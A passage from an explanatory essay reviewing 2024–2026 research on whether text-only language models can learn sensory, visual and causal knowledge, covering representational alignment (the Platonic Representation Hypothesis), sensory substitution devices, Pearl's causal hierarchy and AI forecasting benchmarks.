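Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture and how much people experience it by touch. A feature's connection with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved, and about 26% in the comparison between Gemini and PaLM. They took this as a sign that training on images makes a model's concepts more like a person's, even for senses other than sight.

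However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. OpenAI has not published the details, and Xu and colleagues accept that they could not isolate the effect of images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4, which they cite as further evidence that language models still have trouble with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on text, so its result also weakens the case that images made GPT-4 better.

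*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) better isolates the effect of vision because some of its 30 models came in pairs, each with a text-only model and a model built on top of it that also takes in images. The researchers asked 1,400 written multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. In the four pairs they compared, the models with vision scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, and people got 86%.

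Strangely, nearly all the models did worst on the visual questions. Many of these involved mentally rotating a numeral or folding a rectangle, so they tested spatial reasoning as well as knowledge of how things look. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The small difference within the pairs is more informative, because it shows that adding images to a model's training doesn't automatically improve its answers about the sensory world when it is given only text.

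### Newer models and the effect of a little teaching

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on the idea that low ratings reveal missing experience. GPT-4o-mini takes in images as well as text, yet its ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, no better than chance. The researchers then trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others.

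Before this training, the model and people agreed little about which words have similar sensory and motor profiles, with a correlation of 0.19. Afterwards the correlation was 0.72. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, and even improved the model's ratings of movement, for which it had no examples. Training on multiple-choice questions about perception helped much less.

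The ratings came from people with bodies, so they arguably supplied some of the missing experience, but they included nothing about the words in the test. The model must already have contained a good deal of information about those words, and it seems to have learned mainly how to turn that information into ratings. Because GPT-4o-mini had also been trained on images, the experiment doesn't show that all of the information came from text. It does show that a model's network can contain much more information than its poor answers reveal.

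In *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), 21 more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated 751 nouns on 14 features covering the senses, movement, emotion, social life, space, time and quantity. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, while the researchers estimated that the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.87. Larger models generally did better. The two small Gemma models that the researchers examined more closely were still weak on the senses, but they had internal features that tracked people's sensory ratings better than the models' answers did.

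The same models differed much more from people when they could answer freely. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each. Someone who hears "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings, social life, and associations between words. On average, no model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models mentioned feelings less often than people did and associated words more often. Larger models did no better, and models that took in images did not close the gap.

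The people in that experiment answered in German, which might explain part of the difference, but a second experiment with English speakers gave almost the same result. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that more text may not be enough to remove the difference. They may be right, but the difference seems to be more in habit than in knowledge, because on the 93 words common to both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human standard when they rated features and 32% when they listed whatever came to mind. Developers also train models to answer in a certain style, and models without that training were moderately closer to people.

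### A fair comparison?

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). A book of fairy tales usually has many, because its makers want to attract children, while an instruction manual has few.

Individual sighted people's answers correlated with those of a separate sighted group at 0.72 on average. For blind people the figure was 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of either group. Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to things that benefit from being colourful. Blind participants explained their answers by what the makers intended, and sighted ones often mentioned a book they owned. GPT-4 justified one answer by citing the manuals "I've seen", which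 is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as evidence of how it reached its answer.

Hauptman and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas Xu and colleagues count it among the models trained on images. The version in the colour experiment accepted only text as input, but it may still have been trained on images. This uncertainty weakens the result as evidence about text-only models.

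Even if a model had certainly never received an image, comparing it with blind people would be uneven in both directions. A blind person has touched fur and feathers, has felt the sun on her skin, and can ask a friend what a flamingo looks like. She also knows from her own body what it is to reach for something. Evidence from blind people shows that people can learn a lot about the visual world without sight, but not that they could do so without any senses. Harnad could accept every result about blind people and say that touch and hearing had grounded their words.

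A language model can learn from far more words than a person encounters. A person who reads and hears 30,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 330 million words. Millière and Buckner report that the largest version of Llama 2 learned from 2 trillion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that is 1.5 trillion words, or more than 4,000 times as many. A model can therefore learn facts that a person would seldom hear. In one of the experiments Hauptman and colleagues review, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white. GPT-4 can state that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. Smaller models still make mistakes such as calling bananas green, apparently because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual.

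Books record the colours of animals, but no one person hears enough of these facts to learn them all. Blind people's mistakes about animal colours therefore don't show a limit on what language contains. A model can also get the facts right without learning them the way a blind person does. It may have memorised thousands of descriptions, while a blind person works out the answer from a few. This difference matters most for things that nobody has described. A blind person can infer the colours of a new toy from what its makers wanted, but a model that relied only on memorised descriptions could not.

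## Do models trained on text and on images form the same picture of the world?

Tests of colour and appearance compare models with people, but researchers can also compare a network trained on text with one trained on photographs to see whether the two treat the same things as similar. The degree to which they do is called representational alignment. If alignment were perfect, a network could learn from sentences any structure that another could learn from photographs.

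### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks with different designs and different kinds of training data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave, who know the objects behind them only by their shadows. A photograph of a harbour and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same harbour, and a network that accounts for enough images or enough text may end up representing the things they show or describe. Huh and colleagues expect this because few ways of representing data work well for many different tasks, larger networks are more likely to find one of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

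If the hypothesis is true, a text-only model misses little of the world's structure by never receiving images. Huh and colleagues infer that language models would gain some visual grounding even without paired images and text, and that such pairs might mainly speed up learning. They don't claim that a text-only model could process a raw photograph. The hypothesis is also relevant to fixed architectures, since it predicts that the choice of architecture will matter less and less. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some support for this in networks that predict how a visual environment changes, but also finds that architecture imposes constraints.

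Part of the case is a mathematical argument about an idealised world, in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event. Some training methods make the similarity K between two items depend on how much more often they occur close together than chance would predict:

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If rain and umbrellas each have a probability of 0.1 and appear together with a probability of 0.05, then K is log(0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1)), which is log 5, or about 1.61. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on sentences both get this number, because each event has one picture and one sentence, so the probabilities are the same. The two networks therefore learn the same similarities, apart from a constant.

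Text and images don't carry all the same information. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when one kind of data carries less information than the other, the information the two share limits how closely their representations can match. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

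### Counting shared neighbours

The vectors of two networks can't be compared directly, since they may differ in length and their coordinates have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They take n photographs with captions. For each item i, they find the k photographs closest to it in the image network, Vᵢ, and the k captions closest to it in the language model, Tᵢ. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share:

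score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| / k

Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2, with the nearest neighbour first:

| Item | Neighbours by caption | Neighbours by photograph | Fraction shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | orange, tennis ball | tennis ball, orange | 1 |
| orange | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, tennis ball | 1 |
| tennis ball | racket, banjo | lemon, orange | 0 |
| racket | tennis ball, banjo | banjo, tennis ball | 1 |
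| banjo | racket, tennis ball | racket, tennis ball | 1 |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here. The language model put the tennis ball next to the lemon only because the list contains just one other fruit. If we compare just the nearest neighbour, only the orange and the banjo match, and the score falls to 0.4.

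Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10, for which the chance level is about 0.01. They compared language models with vision models, including DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, and they say they don't know whether that is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain.

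### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that 1,024 items are too few, for much the same reason that five are. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, so both models pick it. In a large collection, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are good.

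They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for neighbours in ever larger collections. For DINOv2 and the text-only model OpenLlama, going from 1,024 items to 15 million lowered the score from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the fall isn't just an effect of having more items to choose from. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at any level of detail, and these agree on about one neighbour in a hundred.

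When k, the number of nearest neighbors compared, was kept at 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The networks place a photograph of a car among the 150,000 most car-like items, but the ten items closest to it usually differ between networks.

The trend toward greater alignment in better models also looked weaker. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. Newer models scored higher on tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, but their alignment with DINOv2 did not increase correspondingly. The old trend line predicted their alignment less accurately than guessing the average for every model. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

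Another problem is that the original data gave each image exactly one caption, although many sentences can fit one photograph and many photographs can fit one sentence. Koepke and colleagues used data with up to twelve generated images for each caption. The nearest neighbour of an image is then often another image of the same caption, whereas the nearest neighbour of the caption has to be a different caption. The score fell even when they counted such cases as matches. They treat this mainly as a defect of the score, because a low score can result from either real disagreement or a difference in how many items each side has.

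They then asked whether captions simply leave too much out. A multimodal model wrote descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Longer descriptions improved alignment, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Text and image models reached 51–58% of the agreement found between vision models on a measure that uses the full ordering of which pairs of items are more alike. The figure was 83–92% on a measure that mostly reflects the broadest differences. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse categories but organise the details differently, and they compare this to animals with overlapping Umwelten.

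Text and images seem to share part of the fine structure as well as the coarse structure, at least when a model with access to the photographs writes long descriptions of them. Agreement on the ordering of photographs within a single class, such as one breed of dog, was 77–85% of the level for vision models.

### Neighbours, distances and cleaner captions

Gröger and colleagues found a different fault in the earlier evidence. Some similarity measures rise when vectors have more dimensions, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 chances to find a high score by luck, and bigger models give more. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, repeated the search for the best layers each time, and counted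 only scores that beat the shuffled ones. After this correction, measures of overall geometry mostly lost their upward trend. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but no longer on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two distinctions: whether one looks nearby or across the whole collection, and whether one asks which items belong together or how far apart they are. To test which items belong together across the whole collection, the researchers connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. In all 204 pairs of vision and language models, this agreement was above chance after correction, and it correlated with the neighbour score at 0.968. The researchers then gave less credit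 for a shared neighbour when its distance differed between the two models. A moderately strict rule left 39% of the agreement, and a stricter one left about 6%. The results for links were similar.

So the models agree on which things are similar, but not on how similar they are. However, both studies used small collections. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of about a thousand are the nearest 1%, so matching them is a coarse form of agreement, which they also found to be stable.

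The quality of the captions matters as well. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a newer vision model, DINOv3, on three sets of captions. They correlated each language model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with its alignment:

| Captions | Correlation between knowledge and alignment |
|---|---|
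| DOCCI: long, detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia: short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M: short and machine-written | 0.26 (not reliably above zero) |

When they cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length doesn't explain the difference. They found no reliable link between alignment and GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, as one would expect if alignment reflects knowledge of ordinary things. These results revive the trend that Koepke and colleagues thought had stalled, but only for 1,024 items at a time, so they don't contradict the collapse in larger collections.

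Herbst and colleagues also reported that separately trained text and image models scored above 0.3 on good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. CLIP, whose text and image halves learned together from matched pairs, scored lower than the separately trained models. Yet CLIP is very good at finding the right caption for a photograph, so sharing neighbours is different from matching individual items.

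### A theorem about two views of one scene

In October 2026 part of the hypothesis became a theorem. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. Training makes such a network give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, while another part of the procedure prevents it from giving everything the same vector. Suppose one JEPA learns from pairs of photographs of the same scene and another from pairs of captions of the same scene. The theorem states that, for every scene z,

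f_text(caption of z) = Q × f_image(photograph of z)

where f_text and f_image are the trained networks and Q is a single rotation (or reflection) that is the same for every scene. A rotation changes the coordinates but not the distances between points, just as turning a map leaves the towns equally far apart.

In the proof, every scene has its own photograph and its own caption, so both networks have the same training problem with the scenes labelled differently, and therefore the same solutions. The theorem requires a finite world, perfect training, the same pairing of scenes on both sides, and a best solution that is unique apart from rotation. Most importantly for a text-only model, each caption must identify its scene completely. The diary that left out the parcel's colour doesn't meet this condition. Because the theorem assumes that text contains enough information about the world, it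 can't show that this is true, and it doesn't conflict with LeCun's view that text alone contains too little.

Balestriero and LeCun also explain why ordinary language models align less well with vision models. Next-token prediction pairs the beginning of a passage with its continuation, and these share an author's style and wording as well as a subject, whereas two captions by different people share little except the scene. A network whose vectors partly encode style has less in common with a vision model.

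Their experiments support this. They trained a text encoder with 109 million weights on the texts of 940 million web images. On Huh and colleagues' 1,024 items, it scored 0.184 with DINOv2, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. A smaller training run reached 0.109 after 21.6 million samples. Next-token prediction on texts from the same source took 900 million samples, about 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. The result is somewhat sensitive to settings, and another run of the large encoder with one setting changed reached only 0.121.

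But the training requires knowing which texts describe the same scene. For most of the training data, two of the three texts for each image came from a program that captions images. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced these with a paraphrase made from text alone, the score in a smaller experiment dropped from 0.107 to 0.060. Much of the text encoder's advantage therefore came from a system that had processed images, although the encoder itself never received one.

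### Putting the shared structure to use

A text-only model's alignment also depends on how it is prompted. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3 models, which were trained only on text, and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They averaged each model's internal states as it wrote its continuation. Asking the largest model to imagine seeing made its internal states more like those of the vision model DINOv2 and less like those of a network trained on sounds. Asking it to imagine hearing had the opposite effect.

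One caption was only the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a Korean–Chinese cultural centre and a species of lizard. With the visual cue, it wrote about fried rice, omelette and toppings, and the neighbours were other plates of food. Removing the sensory words from such passages reduced alignment. Adding random visual words to captions also reduced it, so the details had to suit the scene. The model also answered yes-or-no questions about images it received only as captions. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14. The gain is small, but like the fine-tuning experiment of Wu and colleagues, it suggests that a model's first response can show less than the model has learned about how things look.

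If two networks arrange things alike, it might be possible to match their vectors without any examples of which captions belong to which photographs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, using photographs and captions of different photographs. Their method sorts each collection into 30 clusters and looks for the pairing that best preserves the similarities between clusters. It repeats this many times and combines the results into a first guess at which photographs go with which captions. Then it alternates between finding the rotation that best fits the guess and using that rotation to improve the guess.

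On average over 21 pairs of models, the true caption for a photograph ranked behind 15.4% of the others. Among 10,000 captions, it would rank about 1,540th, compared with about 6th using CLIP. An earlier method, vec2vec, which translates between the vectors of different text models without paired examples, did little better than chance across text and images. Schnaus and colleagues' rotation sorted small pictures into ten categories with 47.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Results varied widely between models. When Balestriero and LeCun reran the method with Qwen3-8B, the true caption ranked behind only 1.8% of the others and accuracy was 83.4%.

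In practice, the pattern among thousands of ordinary things seems irregular enough to show roughly which words go with which pictures. This eases the worry that the octopus's words might fit some other set of things equally well. The octopus couldn't do the matching himself, because he has no pictures. But the experiment suggests that if he came ashore, he would have much less to learn than a newcomer who had never heard any English.

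Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether alignment between models affects what they do or is only a resemblance. For each word, they computed the direction in which a small change to a network's internal state most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to find the rotation that best lined up these directions in two models, then tested it on words they had left out. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the states that Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, had computed from a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant.

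When they put two photographs side by side and changed the states for only one, Qwen3-VL named the new object only on that side in 92% of tests. Changing the states for a whole image worked 87% of the time. These figures average over four source models, one of which had also learned from images. The three text-only models did slightly better on whole images, at 91%. Without the change, Qwen3-VL almost never named the new object.

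Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so it had already learned to connect the two. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with vision models trained only to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, without any text. In all 437 pairs of models, a rotated direction from the language model made the right class more likely. But the effect was only 23% as large as that of the vision model's own direction, and 20% when they went from vision to language. About two thirds of the effect was shared with closely related classes. Vision models trained without class labels, including DINOv2, didn't align in this way at all. Murphy and Brostow think the method needs a network that outputs names for things. People chose the 1,000 classes, so human concepts shaped these vision models even without text in their training.

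### What agreement would prove

Most of the captions in these experiments came from people who can see or from programs that process images. Agreement between a language model and a vision model is good evidence that text preserves some of the structure of the visible world, but it doesn't show that a text-only model could find that structure without sighted people to write about it. This dependence doesn't weaken the evidence that text contains the structure, since a text-only model by definition learns from what others wrote. It does matter for whether such a model could go beyond what people have noticed.

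Agreement between models doesn't by itself show that they represent the world accurately. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that different embeddings share a semantic structure, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Two networks may agree because people often photograph and write about the same things, or because engineers build networks in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like systems could be part of the explanation. A vision model is also an odd standard for reality, since a photograph doesn't record how heavy a suitcase is. Someone born blind can learn this by lifting the suitcase, but DINOv2 had no way to learn it from pixels.

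Disagreement also proves less than it seems to, because two models can hold the same information and arrange it differently. If two libraries own the same books, but one shelves them by subject and the other by author, a book's neighbours will mostly differ and the neighbour score will be low. In the same way, a language model may place a car among cars of the same make and still have a record of which way it was facing, if the caption mentioned it. To find out, researchers have to look for the information itself, as probing studies do. The score of 0.008 is therefore strong evidence against the claim that text and images lead to the same representation, but only weak evidence for a permanent limit on what text can teach. Where the caption left out which way the car was facing, the limit is real, and it comes from the missing information.

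None of these experiments bears on experiential access. DINOv2 turns photographs into lists of numbers, and nobody has shown that it experiences red. Matching all of its neighbours and distances therefore wouldn't show that a language model does. Even if DINOv2 does experience red, a second network could reproduce all of its similarities without the experience, much as Mary could accurately chart which colours look alike before she left her room.

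## Can a text channel carry sensor readings and experiments?

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, and numbers can be written as text, so a text file can contain the photograph itself. The file then includes details that a caption might leave out, such as which way a car is facing, and that no reader could recover from the caption. The same goes for sound recordings, X-rays and anything else a computer can store. This is the strongest argument against a permanent limit on text-only systems, because it implies that text can carry whatever a digital camera or microphone can.

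### A photograph in digits

Suppose the owner of the greenhouse installs a very crude camera. Its pictures are six pixels wide and four high, and it records the brightness of each pixel from 0 for black to 255 for white. One afternoon it adds this to the log:

```
 40   42   41  210  212   39
 41   40   43  215  211   40
 38   42   40  213  214   41
 41   38   40   45   44   42
```

The temperature readings were only indirect evidence that someone sometimes left the door open. The two bright columns show the open door, with something dark at the bottom of it. The system would have to work this out, for instance by noticing that those columns brighten just before the temperature drops.

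A program could turn the digits back into the original picture, so the digits carry the same information about the greenhouse as the picture does. The camera loses a lot of information about the greenhouse, but it would lose just as much if its pictures went to a vision encoder.

They are an expensive way to carry it. If each number and each gap takes one token, this picture needs 48 tokens. A one-megapixel colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so it needs

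1,000 × 1,000 × 3 × 2 = 6 million tokens

and a minute of video at 30 frames a second needs

30 × 60 × 6 million = 10.8 billion tokens

GLM-5.4 accepts about a million tokens at a time, which is too few for even one such photograph. The 20 trillion tokens in Nemotron 3 Ultra's initial training would be enough for about 31 hours of video.

That is impractical, but a limit that more memory and computing power would remove isn't permanent. The encoding can also be shorter. A compressed file of the same photograph might take 300,000 bytes, or 400,000 characters when written as text in the usual way. Compression makes the file harder to interpret, though, because a small change in the scene can alter a long stretch of it. A vision encoder, which typically turns a photograph into a few hundred or a few thousand vectors, works much better.

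Critics could fairly object that they didn't mean pixel values when they said "text." Bender and Koller's octopus listened to conversation, and LeCun's 30 trillion tokens came mostly from things people wrote. In that case, their claim is about human writing, which is narrower than "text" suggests. Floridi and colleagues' point that all of a model's information has passed through human writing needs the same qualification, because instruments can produce logs without a human author.

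ASCII art, pictures made from keyboard characters, offers a simple test of whether existing models can make sense of pictures presented as text. *ASCIIBench* (2025) points out that language models' training text already contains such pictures, although the characters in them serve as visual marks rather than parts of words. In *ASCIIEval* (2024), models choose what a picture shows from a list. Multimodal models can receive the same picture as text, as an image or as both, so researchers can separate the effect of the format from that of the content. Text has a disadvantage because a tokenizer may merge a run of spaces into one token, so characters that are aligned on the page may not be aligned in the model's input.

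Chalmers expects the format to matter little in the end. Suppose developers converted all of a multimodal model's image data to text and trained a language model of similar size and design on it. He thinks the two should do about equally well on written questions if they are powerful enough. This leaves experiential access open. Perhaps neither model can have anything like sensory experience, both can, or only the multimodal model can, because images play a different role in it. Chalmers tentatively favors the view that both can, because a language model processes written-out images so well that we might count this as a sort of sensing. His argument supports sensory representation better than felt experience, since he doesn't assume that either model feels anything.

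### Pictures on the skin

A text-only AI given the six million pixel values of a greenhouse photo is more like a person who receives a whole picture at once through an unusual sense than like a person who reads the numbers. Someone reading the numbers would take in the digits slowly, one after another, and would not see a greenhouse.

In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues seated blind volunteers in a converted dental chair with a grid of 400 Teflon tips behind their backs. The tips poked the skin in the pattern of a camera's image. According to *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, volunteers learned over days of training to distinguish horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, and more advanced users could tell apart simple objects and even faces. *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* reports that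 blind and blindfolded users could also judge the position, size and number of objects and follow moving targets.

They did this slowly, with an image of only 20 by 20 points. A one-megapixel photograph has 2,500 times as many. The skin of the back could not resolve the image well, and outdoor scenes easily overloaded users.

The tongue is more sensitive, and BrainPort, a commercial descendant of the chair, stimulates it with weak electric currents. Arrays of more than 100 electrodes have made users' vision measurably sharper, although *New Vision for Visual Prostheses* notes that they get in the way of talking and eating. With about 30 seconds of contact, users can recognise simple shapes, detect motion and avoid high-contrast obstacles, but a street scene changes much faster than that. *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck* reports that people could not reliably tell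 basic shapes apart when contact lasted only half a second.

These users can learn the structure of things beyond their reach. Early researchers went further and said that blind people could "see with the skin", a claim that *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* calls optimistic. Tests of recognizing shapes and faces can't settle whether the experience is like seeing, because someone who only felt pokes and inferred the answers from them might do just as well.

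*How well do you see what you hear?* mentions that some researchers count even reading as sensory substitution, since the eyes take in words that would otherwise reach the ears. The devices show that a channel's usual job doesn't determine what information it can carry. But their users, unlike a language model, all had bodies and long experience of touching things in space, so the devices don't show that a model could learn to use pixel values as the users used the pokes.

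The users did better when they could point the camera themselves. Similarly, one explanation for the results on the tongue is that longer contact lets people explore the pattern with the tip. Control helps because it lets users distinguish changes caused by their own movement from changes in the scene. If the pattern slides left each time a user turns the camera right, she can attribute the shift to her own movement, but if it slides left while she holds the camera still, something in the scene has moved.

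### Watching a lamp and switching it on

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Suppose the greenhouse also has a lamp:

| Level | A question about the lamp |
|---|---|
| Seeing | If I find the lamp lit, how likely is it that the greenhouse is warm? |
| Doing | If I light the lamp myself, how likely is it that the greenhouse will be warm? |
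| Imagining | The lamp was lit this morning and the greenhouse was warm. Would it have been warm if the lamp had been off? |

Each morning the log records whether the lamp is lit and whether the greenhouse is warm. On half of the mornings both are true, and on the other half neither is. Perhaps this is a powerful heat lamp, and the gardener tosses a coin to decide whether to use it. Or perhaps it is an indicator light that comes on when the air is warm. In both cases,

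P(warm | lit) = 1

But suppose someone lights the lamp by hand, which Pearl writes as do(lit). Then P(warm | do(lit)) is 1 for the heat lamp and 1/2 for the indicator, because the indicator has no effect and half of all mornings are warm anyway. A reader could find out which lamp it is by lighting it on one cold morning, but not by reading ten more years of the same log.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost every way the causes in a system could be arranged, observations alone cannot settle some questions about the effects of actions. "Almost every" means here that the exceptions have probability zero, like hitting one exact point on a line at random.

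Experiments leave questions about imagining open in the same way. Suppose half of all sprayed seedlings survive, and so do half of all unsprayed ones. The spray may do nothing, or it may save half of the seedlings and kill the other half. A sprayed seedling that dies would have lived without the spray in the second case but not in the first. No experiment can directly show which case is true, because nobody can both spray a seedling and leave it unsprayed.

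Despite the theorem, someone who already knows enough about how a system works can often calculate the effect of an action from observations. Epidemiologists, for example, established that smoking causes lung cancer without running experiments that assigned people to smoke. The theorem applies to any passive observer, not just one limited to text. A camera that recorded only the lamp and the thermometer each morning would leave the same question open.

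### Reading about experiments and running them

Unlike an ordinary passive observer, a text-only model can learn the effects of actions it never took, because people write about what they have done. Its training text might include a gardener's note that she switched on the lamp one frosty morning and the frost was gone by seven. Scientific papers, recipes and repair manuals contain many such reports.

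In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues object that language models may only repeat causal facts that people have stated. Repetition would explain correct answers about smoking, but it wouldn't help with a new device. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested a case closer to the new device. They trained networks only to imitate an expert's experiments, so the networks never chose an action during training. The networks could then experiment on new systems, discover causal links that had not appeared in training and use them to reach a goal. Passive training can evidently teach a learner how to experiment, although these networks still had to act on the new systems.

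A language model acts through its harness. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. A model does this entirely in text when it changes one line of a program, reruns it and reads the new error message. Changing the line is an intervention in Pearl's sense, as is switching on the lamp.

The harness can also connect a model to laboratory equipment. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and carried them out with automated instruments. In one test, it had to identify which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It requested measurements of how much light each well absorbed at different wavelengths, then wrote a program to interpret the resulting file of numbers. It identified the colours correctly after a prompt to think about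 how colours absorb light. GPT-4 may have learned from images, but it received no images of these liquids. It used an instrument to detect a property it could not sense, as a chemist does with litmus paper.

This partly answers Harnad's complaint that a text-only model can't pick a coconut out of a pile. The model can't do it alone, but it may be able to with the right instruments. Harnad could reply that people built the instruments and decided what the numbers would mean. That is true, though most scientists also use instruments that other people built.

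An agent's success can also show what it has learned. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that continues to do well under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reliably reach many different goals requiring several steps must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that its choices are enough to reconstruct that model.

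Suppose the lamp has an unreliable switch. We tell the agent to press it 100 times and let it choose between two goals: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. If the agent chooses "more than k" until k reaches about 70, and "at most k" after that, it is acting as if the switch works 70% of the time. The theorem assumes a fairly simple environment whose whole state the agent can observe, and it doesn't show that any existing language model is general enough to qualify. But it doesn't depend on the format of the agent's inputs. An agent that met the conditions using text alone would have structural access to its environment.

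### Forecasting events that haven't happened

A model may answer an ordinary question about the world by recalling its training text. It can't recall the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, so forecasting is a useful test of whether a system with frozen weights can keep up with the world. *FutureEval*, a benchmark run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, treats forecasting as a test of information retrieval, world modelling and judgement under uncertainty.

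In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). For a yes-or-no event that does happen, Metaculus calculates this score as

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals had given such an event a 60% chance, a deficit of 0.26 points would mean that the bots gave it 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the deficit was about 20 points, which would mean that the bots gave it 49%. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

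The bots had access to current information. In the spring round, Metaculus's own bots received the question, some background, the exact rules for deciding the answer, the date and many paragraphs of news found by a search program. Other entrants designed their own research, and the winner's system also took screenshots of web pages. Most of the best bots ran on models that accept images, so the tie isn't direct evidence about text-only models. But a bot using DeepSeek-V3.2, a text-only model, came fifth in the spring among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself.

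It is less clear how much the news helped. Metaculus also tested one model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven different research setups. The version with a news service scored higher than the one with no research, but their margins of error overlapped. A forecaster can do fairly well on many questions by knowing how often similar things have happened before, which requires no recent information.

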